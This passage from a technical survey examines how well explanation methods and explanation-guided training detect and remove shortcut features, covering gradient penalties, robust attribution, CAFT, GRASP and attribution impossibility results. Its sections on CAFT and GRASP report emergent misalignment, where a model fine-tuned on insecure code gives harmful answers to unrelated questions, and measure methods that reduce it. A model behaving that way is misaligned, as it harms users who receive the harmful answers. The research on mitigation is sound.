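loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε⊙m), y).

Here ℓ is the classification loss, m is the mask of irrelevant features, and the maximum is over all changes ε up to a fixed size. The exact maximum is too hard to compute for most networks, so they try three approximations. The first adds random noise, the second uses gradients to search for the change that most increases the loss, and the third computes an upper limit on the loss across all permitted changes.

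On their Decoy MNIST, an ordinary network scored 15.1%. Random noise raised this to 29.5%, the search to 67.6% and the upper limit to 68.1%. Adding the gradient penalty to either the search or the upper limit gave 96.9%, far more than any of the three achieved alone.

Random noise does poorly because it differs from input to input, so a model can cancel it by averaging over many irrelevant inputs. Suppose D irrelevant inputs all equal the label, and one relevant input equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Heo and colleagues show that a linear model trained with noise on the irrelevant inputs gives them a combined weight of D/(D + K). With K = 10, one irrelevant input gets 9% of the weight, but 90 of them get 90%. Replacing the whole block of irrelevant inputs with one from another example avoids this, because the inputs then change together and averaging them doesn't recover the label.

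Perturbation training uses a mask but no explanation method, so its success isn't evidence for one. It is a useful baseline for the explanation penalty because it shows how much the mask alone helps. The large gain from combining the two methods suggests that the penalty contributes something more, although that extra benefit could come from general smoothing.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it over a region around each training example. Their second term is

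λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m⊙ξ)‖,

where the maximum is over changes ξ to the marked features up to size ε. This rules out the step function above if the region is wide enough to include the step. If the slope never exceeds δ between two values b and b′, then swapping one for the other changes the score by at most δ|b − b′|. A small penalty over a wide region therefore limits the network's reliance on the marked features. The price is that the penalised quantity no longer resembles the gradient that a developer would inspect for a single input.

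They test three approximations on the original kind of Decoy MNIST, with a swatch in a corner:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst digit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 22.4% |
| Gradient penalty at the training example | 92.2% | 85.4% |
| Region, random samples | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Region, gradient search | 93.5% | 89.5% |
| Region, guaranteed upper limit | 97.0% | 94.7% |

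The first two approximations barely improved on the older penalty's average, and only the guaranteed limit improved on it clearly. The gains were larger on film reviews, where Ghitu and colleagues put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. When the two words were assigned at random in the test reviews, ordinary training scored 50.0%, the older penalty 71.4% and the gradient search 86.8%.

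Ghitu and colleagues agree with Heo and colleagues that the older penalty depends on heavy weight decay, the third term of the loss. If so, general smoothing may contribute as much to a recovered test accuracy as the corrected explanation does. In a relevant experiment, Ghitu and colleagues removed masks from the training data and reduced the weight decay in proportion. The older penalty's results fell quickly, which could be due to either change. The version with a guaranteed limit used no weight decay, and its results held up until no masks were left.

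A better control is to apply the same penalty in the wrong place. If the penalty works by correcting the explanation, it should help only when it covers the shortcut, whereas general smoothing should help wherever the penalty is applied. When Ghitu and colleagues moved the masks away from the swatches, their method did worse, especially on a dataset with large masks, so at least part of its benefit depends on location. They also warn that a network prevented from using one shortcut may rely more on another, so a correct mask for a single shortcut doesn't guarantee a better model.

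### Improvements that don't carry over to other explanations

If a penalty really makes a network ignore the swatch, explanation methods that played no part in the training should stop marking it too. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, tested this on Decoy MNIST. For each explanation, they counted the percentage of the swatch's pixels with scores above a threshold, after rescaling the positive scores to run from 0 to 1. A network trained without swatches scored 98.8% on test images. The table gives the test accuracy of networks trained with swatches, followed by the percentage of the swatch that each method marked:

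| Training method | Test accuracy | Input gradients | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 23.1% | 41.3% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 11.9% | 21.0% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| Reward for Grad-CAM on the digit | 96.6% | 21.9% | 40.3% | 46.8% | 53.8% |
| Corrected examples added to the data | 98.9% | 7.3% | 19.0% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

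Both penalties restored most of the lost accuracy, but each removed the swatch mainly from the explanation it penalised and from closely related ones. After the penalty on input gradients, LIME still marked about a third of the swatch. Penalising both input gradients and Grad-CAM reduced this share to about 3% or less for every method except LIME, with no real loss of accuracy.

The network trained with the gradient penalty did as well on random swatches as a network trained without swatches, so it can't have been following the swatch often. This is evidence against Friedrich and colleagues' conclusion that the networks still rely on wrong reasons. LIME's remaining marks are more likely to be false alarms, though the swatch might still change some scores without changing the answer. Rescaling also makes weak marks look strong when the whole explanation is faint. Scoring explanations of the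 network trained without swatches would show how many marks to expect from a model that has never learned the shortcut.

The fourth row of the table shows that accuracy can rise without the explanation being corrected. Rewarding the network for marking the digit raised its accuracy by almost 18 points, although all four methods still marked the swatch nearly as much as before, or more. In a version with clothing instead of digits, the same reward left accuracy at about 58%.

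### Plausible explanations and changed behaviour

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) finds the opposite gap, in which explanations improve more than the model does. Its dataset places items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, which has small grey images in ten classes, at random positions on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the network has to name the item. The shortcut is either a coloured square in the upper-left corner, the type of photograph in the background, or a tint over the whole image. It matches the item's class with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 in training, and 0.1, which is chance, in the decorrelated test set.

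They add one of four objectives to the ordinary loss. Two use the outline of the item to change the training data:

- *Sufficiency* also trains the network to classify the item on a plain background.
- *Uncertainty* trains the network to give all classes equal probability when the item is covered.

The other two use the outline to change the input gradient:

- *Invariance* penalises the share of the gradient outside the item.
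- *Alignment* rewards similarity between the gradient map and the item's outline.

Invariance and Alignment made explanations more plausible, raising the average share of attribution on the item by up to 14 percentage points, but they raised average accuracy on the decorrelated test set by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the explanations less. As in Friedrich and colleagues' results, plausibility improved most clearly for gradient-based explanations and less for LIME, SHAP and occlusion.

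Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks on the item alone and on the shortcut alone. The networks relied on the coloured square even at the lowest correlation, but on the background and the tint mainly at higher correlations. The sufficiency objective shifted reliance towards the item most clearly for the square and for strongly correlated backgrounds, both of which disappear when the background is replaced. It had less effect for the tint, which also covers the item. At the lowest correlation there was little to correct, and no objective helped much.

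The form of the Invariance penalty may explain some of the gap. Because Dembinsky and colleagues rescale each gradient map to add up to 1, the network can reduce the penalty by becoming more sensitive to the item while staying just as sensitive to the shortcut. For example, if the gradient totals 1 on the item and 1 on the shortcut, half of it falls on the item. Raising the item's total to 9 increases that share to 90% without changing the response to the shortcut. Ross and colleagues' penalty can't be reduced this way because it uses absolute sizes, but a network can satisfy it by shrinking all its gradients.

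The penalties may also have been too weak. The Invariance term was sometimes a hundredth of the size of the classification loss, whereas Ross and colleagues recommend making the two about equal. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that even small penalties shifted the explanations and that stronger ones added little. They chose each objective's strength by the model's accuracy on the decorrelated test set, which should have favoured changes in behaviour. A developer who didn't know the shortcut couldn't choose the strength this way.

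One of their results is hard to interpret. With the square at a correlation of 0.95, combining all four objectives improved test accuracy, shifted the network's reliance from the square to the item, and moved the explanations onto the item. But when the researchers removed pixels in the order given by each explanation, the order matched the network's behaviour less well than before. They suggest that the explanations shifted towards the item more than the network's reliance did. The test may also have become harder. When a small square decides the answer, an explanation that ranks it first does well because removing a few pixels changes the prediction, but a network that recognises a coat may not depend on any region that small.

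### Concept ablation in language models

Input gradients are less useful for a language model when the shortcut is a topic or an idea spread over many words. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, work with the model's internal activity instead. Their method, called CAFT, has three steps:

1. Find directions in the activity that stand for the unwanted concept.
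2. Fine-tune the model while removing those directions from its activity.
3. Run the finished model normally, with nothing removed.

Candidate directions come from two methods. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which an ordinary fine-tune changed the model's activity most. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, rewrites the activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. A researcher then reads the texts that produce the highest values along each direction and decides what the direction represents, and this interpretation is the explanation being tested.

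For a direction v of length 1, removal replaces the activity h with h − (v·h)v. When a later unit takes a weighted sum of this altered activity, each training step changes the unit's weights by a multiple of the altered activity, which has no component along v. The unit therefore has no new response to v when v is restored after training.

The test task joins two multiple-choice questions in one prompt, for example one about sports and one about sentiment. The model should answer one and ignore the other, but in every training prompt the cue from the unwanted question agrees with the right answer. In every test prompt the cue conflicts with the right answer, making all of them conflict cases. The training data doesn't show which question is unwanted, so the researcher supplies that information by choosing which directions to remove.

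*Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025), an early workshop paper, used sparse autoencoders and succeeded in 10 of 16 settings. It also removed the effect of a planted link between gender and profession in a pronoun-choice task. In the later work, kh4dien and colleagues report that accuracy on the reversed prompts rose from near 0% to near 100% in some settings, and that sparse autoencoders did better than principal components on these tasks. A score near 0% on these prompts means that the model follows the unwanted question almost every time. If each question has two possible answers, a model that had only lost the ability to use the unwanted question would score about 50%, so a score near 100% shows that the model had learned to use the other question.

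The most informative baselines come from work on a different problem, *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. kh4dien and colleagues compared the directions chosen by researchers with random directions and with those that ranked highest before anyone had interpreted them. The researchers' choices reduced misaligned answers more. Training on fewer examples left more misalignment than CAFT did at the same level of skill at writing insecure code, so CAFT does more than limit how much the model learns. These comparisons serve as controls, as a misplaced mask does, and they support the researchers' interpretation of the directions.

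CAFT is in one respect a stricter test than a penalty on heat maps, because the researchers fix the directions before training and the model can't satisfy the objective by producing a different heat map. But the model can still use the same concept from elsewhere in its activations, and kh4dien and colleagues warn that the removed directions may be "leaky" in this way. CAFT failed on one pair of questions, about subject-verb agreement and pronouns, because they couldn't find separate directions for two such similar ideas. So we can't tell from a failure alone whether the interpretation is wrong or is right about a direction that holds only part of the concept.

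A success also does not show how the model would have used the direction. In a comment on the post by kh4dien and colleagues, a reader called Kei noted that other researchers had *added* unwanted directions during training and got a similar benefit. Both interventions may work by removing the incentive to learn the unwanted behaviour. If so, a success is evidence that the direction matters to learning, but not that the finished model would rely on it in a particular way.

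### Finding the unwanted direction without labels

CAFT needs someone to recognise the unwanted concept. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to do without this. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and examines the change ΔW in each weight matrix. It finds the input direction v that this change amplifies most and the output direction u that results. It then discards the fine-tuned model and starts again, subtracting from each gradient g the part that would rebuild the same connection:

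g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

Unlike CAFT, this leaves the concept in the model's activity and only prevents training from adding new reliance on it along the chosen direction.

The method assumes that the shortcut pushes the weights in one consistent direction, that the intended task spreads its effect over many directions, and that the shortcut's push is much stronger than the task's. Under these assumptions, the match between the direction found and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

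1 − 2T/(S√r)

apart from an error that shrinks with more data. Here S is the strength of the shortcut's push, T is the strength of the task's, and r is the number of directions the task uses. If the shortcut's push is twice as strong and the task uses 25 directions, the match is at least 0.8. If the task uses only one, the guarantee falls to zero.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on the insecure-code problem. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 4.0% of the time by the measure used for CAFT, and GRASP reduced this to zero. GRASP scored 92.3% on the coding task, compared with 93.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. They report that CAFT produced misaligned answers 0.5% of the time and scored 84.8% on the task when it used principal components, compared with 2.4% and 87.3% when it used sparse autoencoders.

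They also applied the same gradient subtraction to a direction found from labelled examples of aligned and misaligned answers. Misalignment fell to 0.6% after one pass through the training data but rose to 3.3% after two. They attribute the rise to the model finding new directions for the same behaviour. With GRASP, misalignment stayed at zero after two and three passes. Measuring success early in training can therefore overstate how completely an explanation has captured a concept.

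Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not test GRASP on the double multiple-choice task, which would be a hard case for it. Both questions predict the answer in every training prompt, and answering one kind of question may use too few directions for the guarantee to apply. The strongest direction would probably correspond to whichever question was easier for the model to use. If that were the intended question, GRASP would steer the model towards the shortcut.

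## What a toy result supports about other models

Suppose an explanation method marks the swatch in Decoy MNIST for every network that relies on it and for no network that ignores it. A developer with a model that reads X-rays would like to conclude that the method will find that model's shortcuts too. This follows only if the X-ray model resembles the toy in the respects that made the method work. The simplest confounded benchmarks have five convenient properties:

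- The shortcut and the intended feature occupy different parts of the input.
- There is only one shortcut.
- In training, the shortcut agrees with the label always or nearly always.
- The network relies almost entirely on one feature.
- The tester knows what the shortcut is.

Few models in use have all five properties. When the shortcut is known in advance, a test can only confirm it, as the user studies showed. If a model lacks any one of the other properties, a correct explanation would look different.

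### Two cues in the same pixels

In Coloured MNIST, the strokes of each handwritten digit are red or green, and the colour predicts the label in training. Shape and colour occupy the same pixels, so a heat map that highlights the strokes is correct whether the network uses shape or colour.

Heat maps can lose the information that distinguishes a colour model from a shape model. Let rᵢ and gᵢ be the red and green values of pixel i. A colour model could compute Σ(rᵢ − gᵢ), which is positive for red digits, and a shape model could compute Σwᵢ(rᵢ + gᵢ), which is the same for both colours. If we multiply each gradient by the pixel's value, each stroke pixel of a red digit scores 1 for the colour model and wᵢ for the shape model, so both maps trace the digit. The gradients differ because the colour model's have opposite signs for red and green, while the shape model's have the same sign. But most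 heat maps merge the colour channels into one brightness per pixel, which discards this difference.

CLEVR-Hans has the same problem with whole objects. Its images are computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and the class depends on which objects are present. One class always contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and in the training images the large cube is always grey. A heat map that marks the cube doesn't show whether the network relies on the cube's size or its colour. An explanation would have to report size and colour separately, and a method's success on a corner swatch isn't evidence that it can do that.

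Counterfactual images can separate overlapping cues, since they change one feature and leave the other alone. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, tested such methods with and without overlap. In their Square dataset, the task is to judge a small square's brightness, and the shortcut is the background's brightness. In CelebA-Blond, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, and the shortcut is the person's sex. They compared their own method, DiDAE, with an older one, SCE, which uses masks to confine its edits to separate regions. They scored each method by retraining the classifier on its images and measuring how much this closed the gap to perfect accuracy on balanced test data.

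SCE closed 90.6% of the gap on Square and DiDAE closed 77.0%. On CelebA-Blond the order reversed, with 23.4% for SCE and 35.5% for DiDAE. Someone who compared the two only on squares would have picked the worse one for faces. The reversal doesn't prove that overlap is the cause, because faces differ from squares in many other ways and SCE had only one run on them. DiDAE also edited faces along two directions fitted to labels for hair colour and sex, so it used information about the shortcut that a developer would usually lack.

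### Shortcuts shared by several classes

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) used an image generator to make about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background. For example, 97% of the bulldogs in one part of the training data are in a jungle, and the rest are on a beach, where the other breeds also appear. In the test data, the breeds appear against backgrounds they never had in training.

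The many-to-many version instead links groups of breeds to groups of backgrounds. In its hardest setting, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and in snow during training, while labradors and corgis appear only in mountains and deserts. The test data swaps the two groups' backgrounds. In training, the background narrows the answer to two breeds but doesn't determine which one is correct. A network could classify every training image correctly by using the background to pick the pair and the dog to pick the breed within it. It would get every test image wrong, because the background would always indicate the wrong pair. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 scored 47.0%, so it followed the background on at most 53% of the test images.

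For such a network, a correct explanation marks both the dog and the background in the same image. The network's reliance on the background is also harder to measure than in a two-class benchmark. Replacing a beach with mountains would change the answer, but an evaluator who tried only snow would see no change and wrongly conclude that the network ignores the background. A heat map of one beach picture can show that the sand matters, but not that snow would serve just as well, so the reader has to compare several maps to work out the rule. Lynch and colleagues tested ways of training more robust classifiers and did not test explanations, so how well any explanation method handles shared shortcuts is still an open question.

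### Weaker correlations and partial reliance

In ordinary photographs, the background predicts the object only loosely. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), networks trained only on the backgrounds of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, chose the right one of nine classes 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. A network that also sees the object can use both. In *Time for a Background Check!* (2020), Sehwag, Oak and colleagues compared 32 networks and found that the more powerful ones were better at predicting the object from the background alone, but were also more often right when the background was missing or replaced. A network can therefore use the background more without using the object less well, and a benchmark in which the network uses only one or the other doesn't cover this case.

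In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) studied a weak correlation between traffic signs and their backgrounds under controlled conditions. They rendered six datasets of German traffic signs, each with 82 kinds of sign and with 500 training and 600 test images of each kind. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) had evaluated the realism of the rendering pipeline against a benchmark of real signs in *Synset Signset Germany*. In three of the datasets, signs appear where German traffic rules make them likely, such as wildlife warnings in the countryside and warnings about children in towns. In the other three, the setting is random. In each group of three, the camera faces the sign directly in one dataset, and its angle varies by a medium amount in another and by a large amount in the third.

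They trained three types of network on each dataset and explained them with Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only the model's outputs. For each image, they computed the share of positive attribution that fell inside the sign. The table gives the average shares for networks trained on front-facing signs. ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network than ResNet-50.

| Network and method | Random backgrounds | Correlated backgrounds |
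|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small, Kernel SHAP | 65.9% | 63.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, Kernel SHAP | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-50, Kernel SHAP | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Small, Grad-CAM | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 91.9% | 90.4% |

Across all camera settings, Kernel SHAP gave the background more weight after correlated training in eight of nine comparisons, and Grad-CAM did so in seven of nine. So both methods respond to a weak cue on average. But the Kernel SHAP differences, based on averages over 16,400 images, were at most 2.6 points. A developer who saw 37% of the attribution on the background for one network could not tell that a network that doesn't use the background would have 34%. Varying the camera angle made no clear difference.

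The networks' behaviour changed very little too. The ConvNeXt-Small trained on correlated, front-facing signs scored 99.88% on test images with the same correlation and 99.80% on images without it, a difference of about 39 errors in 49,200. A countryside background still leaves dozens of possible sign classes, so the network has to use the sign itself. A small shift in attribution may therefore be about right here, whereas on Decoy MNIST it would mean the explanation method had missed the shortcut.

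Sielemann and colleagues also found a reason for background attribution other than a shortcut. When they trained networks on signs of a single shape, the share of attribution inside the sign rose by 3 to 8 percentage points. For ConvNeXt-Small on triangular signs, it rose from 58.3% to 65.7%, more than twice the effect of the background correlation on the same signs. They argue that a network must compare a sign with its surroundings to detect its outline, which is useful only if the shapes differ. The single-shape networks also had 25 classes to learn instead of 82, so an easier task may account for some of the rise.

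Attribution can also be wrong in the opposite direction. *Lost in Context* (2024) shows a heat map that concentrates on a sofa even though the lakeside setting influences the prediction.

It is also unclear whether the backgrounds in the traffic sign images count as shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise from how the data was collected. Planted swatches belong to the second group, whereas the link between wildlife warnings and countryside exists in the world and will still hold when the car is on the road. Networks trained on correlated backgrounds were consistently slightly more accurate than the others on correlated test images. For a deployed model, somebody has to decide whether such a correlation is acceptable for the task, and no explanation method can settle that.

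### A documented shortcut that caused almost no errors

Researchers can make a benchmark more realistic by using a shortcut already found in real photographs. ImageNet's pictures of fireboats often show a jet of water, which earlier work had documented as a shortcut. Bender and colleagues trained a linear probe on features from a pretrained vision model to separate fireboats from lifeboats. The probe scored between 99.6% and 100% on new images, so there were almost no errors to repair.

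They therefore strengthened the shortcut by filtering the training photographs. One of the 6,144 directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary responds to water jets. They kept a fireboat only if that direction was active and a lifeboat only if it was not, which left 1,406 training images. They did not filter the validation or test photographs. A probe trained on the filtered set scored 98.8% on test images with a jet and 93.4% on those without.

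The method then had to find the water jet among all the directions. It fits a simple approximation of the classifier to select candidate directions, edits photographs along each one, and runs the real classifier on the results. An edit counts only if the classifier's output changes and a check confirms that the picture moved in the intended direction. The water jet ranked first, with 92 confirmed changes. Retraining on the edited pictures raised accuracy on images without a jet to 98.1%.

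The photographs are real, but filtering them reintroduced two of the toy's simplifications. It made the correlation almost perfect, and the direction that Bender and colleagues used to filter the images was in the dictionary that the method searched. They accept that recovering this direction checks the ranking and is not a discovery. The unfiltered probe shows that a well-documented shortcut can cause hardly any errors in a particular model, so an explanation of that probe that left out the jet might have been correct.

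A second pair of classes, freight cars and passenger cars, needed no filtering. There the method ranked rail tracks and graffiti just below a direction that reflected the cars themselves. Earlier researchers had reported the graffiti but not the tracks, so finding the tracks is closer to discovery than finding a planted swatch. The evidence for the tracks is weaker than for the jet because many of the edits redrew the whole scene instead of adding rails, and something else in the picture may have changed the answer. Retraining raised the average accuracy over four groups of images from 96.4% to 97.2%, but one group had only 28 images, and classifying one more of them correctly would raise the average by 0.9 points.

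The same method gave much cleaner results on a toy whose images each contain a few of 1,000 possible three-digit numbers. It ranked the directions for the intended number and the planted one as the top two, and every other direction scored zero. On the boat pictures, one direction seemed to change the classifier's answer 309 times in the approximation, but only four of those changes also occurred when checked on edited pictures. A tester who had used only the toy would have had no reason to think the check mattered.

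### Easy cases and unusual cases

Each of the five properties makes the explanation method's job easier, so failing a toy benchmark should count against a method more than passing counts in its favour. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that half of all methods would work on real models, and that 95% of those methods pass the toy test, as do 60% of the rest. A pass then raises the chance that a method works on real models from 50% to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%.

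The argument depends on the 95% figure, which holds only if almost any good method can handle the toy. But a toy can be unusual in a way that makes good methods fail. LIME's failure on the continuous columns of Iris-Cancer may be an example. If only 60% of the methods that work on photographs could pass a test on continuous columns, and 60% of the methods that don't work on photographs could pass it too, then neither a pass nor a failure would change the odds that a method works on photographs.

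In Bender and colleagues' results, one failure on the toy benchmark Square carried over only in part. DAE, an older counterfactual method, did not change the classifier's answer for any Square image in any of four runs. On CelebA-Blond, it changed the answer for 54% of the images in a way that a second, separately trained classifier confirmed. DAE can therefore produce working counterfactuals, which the Square result alone would not have suggested. But retraining on its CelebA-Blond images closed only 5% of the accuracy gap on average, and results varied widely between runs, so the Square result was a correct indication that DAE lacked practical value.

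A tester can check whether a toy is easy or just unusual by changing the feature suspected of being unusual and keeping the rest the same. For LIME, the tester could replace the four flower measurements with a single category, such as the species name, and train a new network. If LIME then found the shortcut, its earlier failure would be due to the continuous columns and would not be a reason to distrust it on images. An unusual feature can also help a method, as black backgrounds helped methods that multiply gradients by pixel values.

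### What no test can guarantee for SHAP and integrated gradients

Tests on a few datasets can't cover every model, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that one family of methods, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients, can't be guaranteed to always work. Two properties define the family. Both refer to a baseline, which is a set of comparison inputs such as the training data or a single blank image.

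- A method is *complete* if its scores for an input x add up to f(x) minus the model's average output on the baseline.
- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

The user wants to know how the model responds when one feature moves within some range around its current value, for example whether the output changes at all. The theorem has two conditions. Some baseline values must lie outside that range, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. The result is that any rule for answering the question from the scores alone satisfies

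specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest probability of correctly classifying any model that responds to the feature. Specificity is the same for models that don't respond. Tossing a coin gives one half for each, which reaches this limit.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be x = 0 and the baseline be x = −1. Completeness then fixes the score at f(0) − f(−1), whatever the model does in between. Model A outputs 0 everywhere. Model B outputs 0 at x = −1, falls in a straight line to −1 at x = −0.2, then rises steeply through 0 at x = 0 to +1 at x = 0.2. Both models get a score of 0, although small changes in x around the input have no effect on A and a large effect on B.

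The input gradient at x = 0 is 0 for A and 5 for B, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always succeed if the changes in question are small enough. For larger changes, gradients fail as they did earlier, when the gradient was flat even though the shortcut worked.

Restricting the class of models can avoid the result because the proof needs a model that can behave one way near the input and another way far from it. A linear model responds to feature j with the same weight wⱼ everywhere. The feature's score is wⱼ times the difference between its value and its baseline average, so dividing by that difference recovers wⱼ. Limiting how steep the model can be is not enough, since the proof still works with gentle slopes.

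Restricting the models to a small class doesn't always help either. Bilodeau and colleagues consider f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and state that at x = 1 the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models. The claim seems to require a baseline that averages zero, though they don't state this condition. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. For any a between 0.5 and about 2.8, which covers 31% of the models, the score is negative even though increasing x would increase the output.

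The theorem is less of a problem for tests with planted shortcuts than its title suggests. It concerns changes within a range that excludes part of the baseline, whereas swapping a block can replace it with any value from the data. Suppose a shortcut has two equally common values and the model uses nothing else. SHAP with the training data as its baseline then gives the shortcut exactly half the change in output that a swap would cause, which is the quantity a shortcut test needs. With more than two values, the score can still be zero if the current value happens to produce the average output.

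Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions fail on trained networks as badly as in the worst cases in the proof. They trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections, then checked whether an attribution could identify the features whose small changes most affected the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, so continuous columns don't always make LIME fail, although the task and the version of LIME differed from those used with Iris-Cancer. On images, every method was close to guessing, but each feature was a single pixel, so this result is little evidence of how the methods would score a whole swatch.

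Their alternative is to skip the attribution and query the model directly. To test one feature, draw n random values from the range, run the model on each, and report that the feature matters if any output moves by more than a threshold ε. This never raises a false alarm about a feature that has no effect. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature and the range has width δ, the sensitivity is

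1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

When 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 queries give a sensitivity of 90%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In one example, ten pixels of a watermark take roughly 20,000 queries to reach a similar sensitivity. Swapping whole blocks between real examples takes far fewer queries because it tries only values that occur in the data. Both methods require someone to name the feature first.
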